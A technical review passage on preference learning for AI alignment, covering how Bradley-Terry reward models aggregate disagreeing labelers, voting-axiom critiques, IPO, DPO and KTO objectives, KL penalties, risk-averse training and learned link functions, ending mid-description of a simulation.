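Researchers can learn how people make trade-offs by asking them to choose between options that differ in several respects. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from two studies in which 55 people decided which of two patients should get a donated kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in how many dependents they had, how many years of life the transplant would add, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed.

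Their model first turns each feature into a score, using a curve learned from each participant's choices, then adds up each patient's scores and compares the two totals. A learned curve can level off, jump at a threshold or ignore the feature. It can also depend on one other feature. The rule for combining the scores is fixed in advance. One version uses the logistic curve to turn the difference between the totals into a choice probability, and another picks the patient with the higher total. The researchers also assumed that each feature pushes the decision in only one direction.

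They derive this structure from axioms. One requires that the choice rate between options A and C be determined by the rates between A and B and between B and C. Together with two more technical conditions, it implies that some link function converts score differences into choice rates, but it doesn't fix the function's shape. Only Luce's axiom about the odds between two options implies that the function is logistic. For an option's score to be the sum of scores for its separate features, the effect of changing two features must also be determined by the effects of changing each alone.

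The version with the logistic curve predicted 90% of held-out choices in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression, which gives every feature a constant weight. For simulated decision-makers who followed known rules of thumb, it predicted 89% of choices, compared with 85% for logistic regression. The extra flexibility therefore adds little accuracy with real people, and its main benefit is showing how each participant seems to decide. For one participant, the step from no dependents to one counted far more than the step from one to two, and the years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. No constant exchange rate between dependents and years of life could describe those choices, although the gain in accuracy was again small (78% compared with 76%).

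This comes closer to measuring people's trade-offs than tuning a curve on win rates does. Applying it to a language model would be harder, because an essay has no short list of numerical features and someone would have to choose which to measure. The participants also chose between patients whose gains in lifespan were stated as fixed numbers, so their curves show how they trade one feature for another but not how they would weigh a transplant that might fail.

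### How many people, or how much

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant because moral judgments vary so much between people. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, the other 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B. But average utility is higher for B, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If B's supporters preferred it by 1,000 units, the model would still score A 0.41 higher.

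Mistakes in individual choices would help correct the pooled reward. If each person chose according to their own Bradley-Terry model, A's supporters would pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters would almost always pick B. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward would favour B by 0.25. But this correction is weak and unreliable. If A's supporters preferred it by 2 units instead of 1, A would win 53% of the comparisons and the pooled reward would favour A again, even though average utility would still favour B by 2.8.

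An assistant that doesn't know which user will receive its answer faces a gamble, and averaging utility across users treats that gamble like any other. Averaging requires a common unit for different people's utilities. Gamble utility cannot supply one, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Someone who thinks comparing utility between people is meaningless may reasonably prefer to count how many users prefer each answer. Counting also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) acknowledge as a danger in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

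In the main example given by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeler's identity, instructions and mood are also hidden context.

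### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to choices with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the maximum-likelihood rewards make each option's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

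*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies this result to five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although a majority likes blue best. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these choices gives 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time.

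Without green, the same five people would give blue a lead of 0.41. The reward therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data, which for a language model are the answers it wrote for the labelers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner for this reason. It adds that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable, and suggests that this may partly explain why chatbots can seem like a safe average.

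Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe how pooling affects strength of preference. Each option's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile within that person's own utilities. A person who finds one answer disastrous and the rest fine gives it the same lowest percentile as a person who finds it only slightly worse than the rest. If each person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, converting them to percentiles compresses both ends of the scale, where the largest gains and losses are.

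The pooled reward still normally ranks options by average utility if people's disagreements about each option are independent and follow the same distribution, as it would if people differed only by random noise. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method given only error-free comparisons from a mixed group can always rank options by average utility, however much data it has.

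### Using disagreement as a warning

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single reward for each answer with a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The chance that people prefer A to B is then

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced reward levels. Neither measures the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. The spread represents hidden context, and it would remain with unlimited comparisons.

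The researchers tested the method on the Anthropic comparisons, where some labels record which answer was more helpful and others record which was more harmless. When a reward model trains on all the comparisons together, the standard used for each one is hidden context. The risk-averse versions of the reward models rank answers by the 1st percentile of the range of scores learned for each answer. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary requests.

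| Reward model | Training comparisons | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

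The two distributional models did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks until the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of predicted reward. The better one then had roughly half the standard model's jailbreak rate, with a loss of two percentage points in accuracy on helpfulness. The test measured how the reward models ranked given pairs of answers, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

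Risk aversion here means avoiding answers that look bad from some point of view, which is different from avoiding actions that might turn out badly. The 1% level is again the designer's choice. In principle, this risk aversion could help the poorer students in the Pell Grant example, because leaving the grants out is very bad for some people, while mentioning them is only a nuisance to others. But the formula uses only the sum of the two spreads, so a single choice rate between mentioning the grants and leaving them out doesn't determine which answer has the wide spread. The model would have to learn that from comparisons with other answers. The impossibility result also applies to the averages these models learn.

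### What pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. It defines the method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 3 means that users could get only a third of what was possible. The paper assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses A over B with a probability equal to the logistic function of b times the difference in utility, where b measures how reliably people choose the option with higher utility.

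They first consider training with no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

RLHF can do worse than this, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the same number.

| b | How often the strongest possible preference prevails | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
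|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Oddly, the guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. Mistakes are the only evidence in these data of how strongly people prefer one option to another, and reliable people make mistakes only when they hardly care which option they get. If people make no mistakes at all, the Borda count has no finite guarantee.

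A small example shows why no method can reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility from pooled choice rates alone. Let b be 5, and suppose that a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group nearly always chooses it, while the second group chooses against it only 62% of the time. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so every comparison comes out at about 50%, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

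The result is worse for RLHF when training has to keep the policy close to the starting model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with b. Gölz and colleagues show this with a construction that has three answers, where almost all the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rare comparison between the other two answers badly. But the policy has to stay close to the starting model, so it can only choose between those two, using the least accurate part of the reward model. The construction needs comparisons that look very different from what the starting model writes. It is an open question whether RLHF can fail this badly when labelers compare the starting model's own answers, as they often do.

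Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It uses no reward and looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy within the same limit.

These are worst cases and are weak evidence about a typical chatbot. They also rest on the strong assumption that everyone has the same b and the same range from 0 to 1. This assumption provides the common unit that gamble utility lacks, but it makes a careful labeler appear to care more than a careless one with identical preferences.

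### The argument over voting axioms

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward learning by the standards that social choice theory applies to elections. It shows that Bradley-Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms. One axiom it considers is Pareto optimality, under which an answer that everyone prefers to another must rank above it. Another is pairwise majority consistency, under which the method must return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices between pairs form one without contradictions. The fitted rewards in the colour example violate this second axiom, because they rank red, blue, green when the majority's ranking is blue, red, green.

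The Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues, however, study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, where raising one answer's reward also changes the rewards of answers that share its features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best-fitting reward can violate both axioms in that setting. Ge and colleagues propose new rules with stronger guarantees, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a practical algorithm with fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

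In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why RLHF succeeds despite failing such elementary tests. They argue that the failures depend on several people judging the same pair. In practice, each pair usually has one labeler, so the data record every comparison as a clear win for one side. They show that under this condition RLHF returns the majority's ranking when one exists, and gives the highest reward to any answer that beats all the others.

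The condition is realistic, but the reply is weaker than it seems, because the majority on each pair is then just one person's choice. If a single person from the colour example compared red with blue, there would be a 40% chance that the data recorded a win for red, and the guarantee would apply to that record instead of the group's preferences. Reward models also generalise across similar answers judged by different people, so they still average those people's judgements in another form.

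The guarantee also requires a majority ranking to exist. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no majority ranking exists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain under general preferences as the pool of labelers grows. Real labelers may agree enough to make cycles rarer.

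When several labelers compare each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their individual choices with the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority votes, so blue comes first. They add that RLHF still fails a further test they propose, of fairness between groups of people.

Training on majority labels corrects the order of the options but loses the distances between them. Blue now wins all its comparisons and green loses all of its own, so the gaps between rewards would grow without limit if large rewards were not penalised. The usual penalty on squared rewards puts red exactly halfway between blue and green, whether the majorities were 51% or 100%. A policy that maximises average reward would then give up a certain red for any gamble that yields blue with probability above one half and green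 otherwise.

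## What policy training does with the reward

If a coding assistant writes three programs for the same request, tests them all and delivers the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. Rewards of 0, 3 and 4 lead to the same choice as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. Policy training usually depends on the distances between rewards as well, because they affect how often the policy writes each answer and which requests it improves at the expense of others. Choices between gambles also depend on these distances.

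### How the KL penalty uses distances

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β). Suppose the starting model writes a broken program, a patch and a working rewrite equally often, their rewards are 0, 3 and 4, and β is 1. The best policy then writes them 1.3%, 26.5% and 72.1% of the time. If the patch's reward falls from 3 to 1, the answers keep the same ranking but the shares become 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. The sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore affect the policy, even though nothing in this example is uncertain.

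With β at 1, the policy produces the rewrite rather than the patch at odds of 2.7 to 1, the same odds at which people prefer the rewrite. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only the highest-reward answer, and the size of the reward differences no longer affects its output for that request.

They still matter when training has to trade a gain on one request against a loss on another, as in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example.

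### Averaging win rates instead of log-odds

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write policy training as a choice of one function, Ψ. The policy maximises

average of Ψ( P(y over y′) ) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here y is the policy's answer, and y′ is a comparison answer from a fixed source, such as the model whose answers the labelers saw. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

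If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the comparison answers leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. If Ψ is the identity, the objective becomes identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains the policy toward answers that people would choose over the comparison answers as often as possible. IPO needs no reward model.

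Under the identity, raising the choice rate from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as much as raising it from 0.89 to 0.99. In log-odds, the first step adds 0.41 and the second adds 2.50. Which measure is better depends on why people disagree. If each person has a firm opinion, both steps please ten more people in every hundred, which favours the identity. If people disagree because their judgments of quality waver, the step to 0.99 takes a much larger improvement in quality, which favours the log-odds.

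IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption but still implies an attitude to risk, which depends on the comparison answers. Suppose people's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with rewards of 0, 3 and 4 for the broken program, the patch and the rewrite. The table shows the probability of success a rewrite needs before each method ranks attempting it above a sure patch.

| Comparison answers | IPO | Log-odds |
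|---|---|---|
| All broken programs | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| All patches | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| All working rewrites | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Equal mix | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A patch already beats a broken program 95.3% of the time, so a rewrite can add only three points and isn't worth much risk. If the comparison answers are working rewrites instead, a patch wins only 27% of the time and a broken program 2%, so a failed rewrite loses less. A developer who took the comparison answers from a better model would therefore make the assistant take more risks, without asking anyone about risk. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies IPO partly because its solution separates the effect of the comparison answers from that of the starting model.

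### Preferences that are nearly certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue for the identity mainly because the log-odds can lead to overfitting. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy never produces the losing answer, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as people come closer to agreement.

Small samples often make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If people choose an answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it in 51% of cases, and a single label is always unanimous. A policy fitted exactly to such data would rule out answers that a fifth of people prefer.

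With the identity function, a unanimous win has only a finite value. If the starting model produces two answers equally often, a model trained with IPO produces the unanimous winner with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5/β)). That is 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1, so the developer's choice of β still has an effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring IPO: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term.

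This was tested with three possible answers. Each pair was compared once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. The policy trained with DPO gave only the top answer at every β tested, while the one trained with IPO stayed near the starting model when β was large. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it involved no language model.

The argument is also weaker against RLHF with a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that these reward models underfit unanimous data, partly because developers regularise them, and so produce finite rewards. DPO lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

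Limiting the value of a win also limits how badly an outcome can score. Suppose only one person in ten thousand prefers the broken program to the patch, and the comparison answers are all patches. An IPO assistant then attempts the rewrite once its success rate reaches 0.68, the same threshold as with the straight-line link function. With log-odds, the threshold is 0.90. If the concern is avoiding disasters, the bounded scale may therefore be more dangerous than the log-odds scale.

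In practice, IPO trains on individual labels. For each labelled pair it pushes

log( π(winner)/π(loser) ) − log( π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser) )

towards 1/(2β). The target is the same for every pair. If many people label the same pair and a share p choose the first answer, their labels pull the policy towards (p − 0.5)/β on average, which brings back some information about strength. With one label per pair, the network has to infer that information from similar pairs, as a Bradley-Terry model does.

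A fixed target can also be too small to overcome the starting model's bias, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the starting model writes the worse answer ten times as often as the better one, a policy that hits the target exactly will still write the worse answer more often unless β is below 0.22.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves. Both could fall a hundredfold without changing the loss, with the freed probability going to answers nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a related gap in their own appendix, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the comparisons leave out one of three answers. IPO therefore prevents the infinite ratios it was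 designed to prevent but doesn't guarantee that the whole policy stays close to the starting model.

### What a request is worth under a KL penalty

The KL penalty also gives each request a value, the highest score that any policy can reach on it. This value follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. Here π* is the best policy, and the term is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers. Substituting this formula for the reward in the training objective turns the objective for a policy π into

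β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best attainable value is therefore

β log E[exp(r/β)]

where E is the average under the starting model.

Suppose the starting model's answers to a request have a reward of 0 or 2 equally often. With β at 1, the request is worth log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43, whereas a request whose answers all have a reward of 1 is worth 1. The value of the mixed-reward request rises to 1.93 when β is 0.1 and falls to 1.05 when β is 10.

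The formula matches the certainty equivalent of someone in Bell and Raiffa's exponential family with k = −1/β, who is risk-seeking in reward. But the extra 0.43 comes from producing the better answer more often, rather than from a taste for risk. Training raises the chance of the better answer, which earns a reward of 2 instead of 0, from 50% to 88%. This gives an average reward of 1.76, from which a KL penalty of 0.33 is subtracted.

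The policy can't do this when chance acts after the response. If every available answer earns 0 or 2 with equal probability, each has an average reward of 1, and the request is worth 1 at any β. A coding assistant that attempts a rewrite can't choose whether it succeeds, so the formula should use the attempt's average reward, 4p, where p is the probability of success. This equals the patch's reward of 3 at the familiar threshold of p = 0.75.

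If the formula instead used the attempt's possible results, as though the assistant could pick among them, the threshold would fall to 0.36 when β is 1. A developer can build this mistake into training by collecting finished attempts and patches, weighting each one by exp(reward), and training the policy to imitate the weighted examples. A successful rewrite then counts 55 times as much as a failed one and a patch counts 20 times as much, so the policy learns to gamble when the chance of success is above 0.36. Averaging Bradley-Terry strengths instead of their logarithms gave the same threshold.

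Even when training accounts for chance correctly, the KL penalty affects how the assistant appears to treat risk. With β at 1 and a starting model that proposes rewrites and patches equally often, the trained assistant attempts the rewrite 27% of the time when the chance of success is 0.5. If the starting model proposes rewrites ten times as often as patches, the trained assistant attempts them more than half the time whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.17, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the reward encourages recklessness. With β at 0.1, that threshold rises to 0.69.

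### Replacing the average with a risk measure

Several methods replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad results. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of the distribution. At the 10% level, this is the average reward in the worst tenth of cases. By this measure, the coding assistant's patch still scores 3. An attempted rewrite scores 0 if it fails at least a tenth of the time, and it matches the patch only when its chance of success reaches 97.5%.

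Zhao and colleagues apply such risk measures to the randomness in what happens after the agent acts. In each round, their algorithm, RA-PbRL, runs two policies and learns which of the two resulting sequences a person prefers. It then narrows down the rewards and transition probabilities that could explain the data so far. The algorithm can apply the risk measure once, to the total reward of a whole sequence, or repeatedly at every step, which is more conservative. Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average shortfall per round, relative to the best risk-averse policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

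That guarantee assumes the link function is known. Zhao and colleagues say that reward cannot be estimated otherwise, though it can be when the data are rich enough for Kallus's theorem to apply. But their algorithm doesn't learn the link function, so if developers supply the wrong one, it will converge on the worst tenth of a distorted distribution.

Policy training can also be cautious where data is scarce. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) learn a range of rewards for each piece of behaviour, with less confidence where people made few comparisons. They set the average reward to zero, so each reward is the log-odds of beating average behaviour, and train the policy on CVaR. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly modifies the Ψ objective, using a conservative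 estimate of Ψ where the choice rate is uncertain.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot could reach its goal through a region where random disturbances affected its movement. The CVaR policy spent 21.8 time steps per run in that region, against 53.2 for a policy that used the same reward model but maximised the average. Its average reward was lower (−1,896 against −1,768), but its reward in the worst tenth of runs was higher (−2,215 against −2,635). This is good evidence that the risk measure itself changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence about learning caution from people, because the researchers generated the preferences by computer, and those preferences already took time spent in the risky region into account.

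*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, which guards against drift from the starting model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An earlier method adds up the average drift at each token, and Ra-DPO replaces that average with a risk measure. Ra-DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chatbots, it won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 52.2% for the version with the ordinary average and 44.7% for DPO. (The paper is inconsistent about which model was the opponent.) Drift may be worth avoiding, but it is different from the user's risk, because a model that stays very close to its starting point can still recommend a reckless rewrite.

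*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) adds risk measures to Nash learning from human feedback, which pits policies against one another. Its method penalises an answer whose win rate varies a lot across opposing answers. The paper reports better safety results with no statistically significant drop in overall win rate.

Their motivating example is an answer that part of the population loves and another part hates. But the version they develop in most detail applies the risk measure only to the opponent's answers. If half of people choose a divisive answer over every alternative and the other half never do, its win rate is 50% against every alternative, so the penalty doesn't affect it. Their general framework can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators, which would penalize the divisive answer if the data recorded each annotator's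 group.

### Whether risk measures correct the reward

In the coding example, a policy that maximises CVaR at level α accepts α times the failure rate accepted by a policy that maximises average reward. At the 10% level, the accepted risk of a broken program falls from 25% to 2.5% with Bradley-Terry rewards, and from 12% to 1.2% with rewards from the Cauchy curve. CVaR adds to the caution that already comes from the reward's curvature, but the assistant trained on Cauchy rewards is still about twice as cautious as the one trained on Bradley-Terry rewards.

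A developer could choose α to cancel an error in one gamble, but the same α can make the error in another much larger. Suppose people's choices follow the Cauchy curve, and they take a gamble only if its success rate is at least 0.88, where Bradley-Terry gives a threshold of 0.75. CVaR at the 50% level raises the Bradley-Terry threshold to 0.875, which nearly removes the error. If the two choice rates are swapped, people's threshold is 0.12 and the Bradley-Terry threshold is 0.25, which the same CVaR raises to 0.63. No value of α would help in the second gamble, because Bradley-Terry is already too cautious there and CVaR can only add caution.

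Some measures do avoid the problem. An assistant that ranks actions by the 10th percentile of reward attempts the rewrite only when its chance of success is above 90%, under every increasing link function, because a percentile depends only on the order of the results. But the assistant ignores how bad the worst 10% of results are, so a 9% chance of destroying every backup doesn't deter it. Zhao and colleagues' guarantees don't cover such measures, because the guarantees require the weights on different parts of the distribution to change gradually.

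A risk measure is still the right way to represent people's concern about the worst case if no utility scale can express it. Zhao and colleagues' general objective gives each part of the reward distribution its own weight, as Quiggin's and Buchak's theories do. But the rewards also have to be the right utilities, and someone has to find out how much weight people give to bad results. In all these methods, the developer sets the level of caution.

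### Prospect theory as a training loss

KTO, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes its functional form from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. Further gains or losses matter less and less, and a loss usually weighs more than an equal gain. Zhang and colleagues describe KTO as fitting how people choose under uncertainty.

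KTO's data contain no gambles, however. People mark single answers as desirable or undesirable. With s for the log of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's, and z for a reference point based on the policy's overall drift, training maximises the average of

- λ_D × logistic(β(s − z)) for a desirable answer
- λ_U × logistic(β(z − s)) for an undesirable one

The S-shaped logistic curve resembles the value function in prospect theory, but the developer sets the weights λ_D and λ_U, and nobody estimates the curve from the labelers' own choices under risk.

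The formula itself encodes an attitude to risk. Suppose the assistant recommends rewriting a program, and people approve if the program works and disapprove if it breaks. With the reference point held fixed, training makes the recommendation more likely whenever the chance of success exceeds λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D). This threshold is one half if approval and disapproval have equal weight, and two thirds if disapproval counts double. It doesn't depend on whether failure wastes ten minutes or a year's work, because both get the same label. KTO won 50.2% in Zhang and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparison, which is some evidence about the quality of its answers but not about how it handles gambles.

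### Measured risk attitudes of trained models

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave trained language models the kinds of questions economists ask people, and had them answer as people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds. The models did reasonably well on simple questions and worse on complex ones.

The first version of Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gives detailed results for two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, with 400 invented people. When asked what kind of investor each person was, Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but 24.5% of the men. The researchers then had the models play each person and compare gambles with sure sums, and fitted a prospect-theory curve to the answers. In this curve, a gain of x dollars has value x^a, and a loss of x dollars has value −λx^b. Tversky and Kahneman's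 1992 estimates for people are included for comparison.

| | Exponent for gains (a) | Exponent for losses (b) | Weight on losses (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.22 | 1.12 | about 0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.00 | about 1.03 |
| People (1992) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 |

OLMo's choices almost exactly followed the average payoff in dollars. Llama was risk-seeking for gains and weighted losses about half as much as gains. Its exponent for losses was above 1, which implies risk aversion, although the researchers read it as a sign of risk-taking. With such an exponent, a $100 loss is more than twice as bad as a $50 loss, so a sure loss of $50 is better than an even chance of losing $100. The parameters hardly differed between male and female characters, even though Llama had described the two groups very differently. A model's description of someone's caution is therefore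 a poor guide to the gambles it will choose for that person.

The question's wording may explain part of OLMo's result. The published example states the gamble's average value, which gives the model a number to compare with each guaranteed amount. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would act if it had to work out the odds itself.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change these attitudes with DPO. The first version of their paper describes pairs of statements, such as one about the thrill of risky bets and one preferring lower-risk options. The preferred statement in each pair was the one that matched the character. The published version reports that DPO improved the parameters for losses. Risk attitudes can evidently respond to preference training, but here the statements were about risk. DPO used the same logistic curve for cautious and bold characters, so the curve can't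 account for differences between them.

Other studies look at post-training as a whole. Ouyang (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, found attitudes ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking among 30 language models, and reports that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty shifts these attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to measure how post-training affects risk behaviour, drawing on behavioural economics and personal finance. Post-training changes the examples, the instructions and the model's distance from its starting point together, so a shift in attitude could come from any of these.

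None of these studies isolates the effect of the preference formula. To do that, researchers would have to train copies of one starting model on the same comparisons, vary the link function or Ψ, and keep each copy equally far from the starting model. They would also need tasks in which the model acts and chance then determines the result. Questions about dollars could miss the effect, because no chance outcome follows a written recommendation to take the sure $40. If labelers like reading cautious advice, training with any of the formulas will reward it, and the model may sound prudent about money while still attempting the rewrite at 75%.

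## Learning from comparisons without fixing the formula

A developer who distrusts the logistic curve can avoid guessing at another formula. Some methods learn the curve from the same comparisons that train the policy. Others use only the order of the answers, or avoid reducing each answer to a single reward. All these methods still turn comparisons of finished answers into a rule for acting, and that rule determines which gambles the policy takes.

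### Fitting the curve along with the policy

Semiparametric preference optimization (SPO), the method of Kallus, begins like DPO from the fact that any policy implies a reward. For two answers y₁ and y₀ to a request x, a candidate policy π implies that y₁ leads by

t = log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x) )

Statisticians call t an index because the request and the answers can affect the choice rate only through this one number. The choice rate is F(t), where F is the link function. DPO assumes that F is logistic and adjusts the policy until the predicted rates fit the labels. Kallus requires only that F increases with t.

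Even if F is not fixed in advance, rich enough comparisons determine the sizes of the leads, except for their unit. The developer compensates for the missing unit after training by strengthening or weakening the policy's changes until its average KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

Kallus gives three ways to train the policy. One of them, Profiled SPO, finds the best-fitting rising curve for each candidate policy, then looks for the policy whose curve fits most closely. To find the curve, the algorithm sorts the pairs by t and writes 1 where people chose y₁ and 0 where they chose y₀. Wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, it replaces both with their average, so 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Training alternates between adjusting the policy and recomputing this stepped curve. The resulting loss is rough, which makes a good policy hard to find.

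Orthogonalized SPO estimates the curve by regression. To predict the choice for one pair, it calculates how often people chose y₁ in other pairs with a similar t, giving the closest pairs the most weight. It then adjusts the policy to make the actual labels more probable. Small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, so a moderately accurate curve is enough. But the estimated curve can slope downwards, so a policy that ranks every pair the wrong way round fits as well as the right one. After training, the developer has to check whether t rises or falls with people's choices, and reverse the policy's changes if it falls.

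Ranking SPO doesn't estimate a curve. If wider leads produce higher choice rates, t should usually be higher for pairs in which people chose y₁ than for pairs in which they chose y₀. The learner looks for the policy that gets this order right most often across pairs of pairs. Counting correct orderings gives a network no slope to follow, so Kallus uses a smooth substitute. If s is the lead that the policy gives to the winner of a comparison, DPO minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−s)), while the ranking version minimises the sum of

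log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

over all pairs of comparisons i and j. A batch of 128 comparisons gives 16,384 terms. This substitute brings back a logistic curve, and Kallus's convergence theorem for ranking doesn't cover it.

### Tests with a known reward

Kallus first tested the learners on simulated choices. Each request was a list of 20 random numbers, there were 10 possible actions, and a small neural network with random weights supplied the true reward. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The simulated people chose according to an average of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by d:

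F(u) = ½ σ(4(u − d)) + ½ σ(4(u + d))

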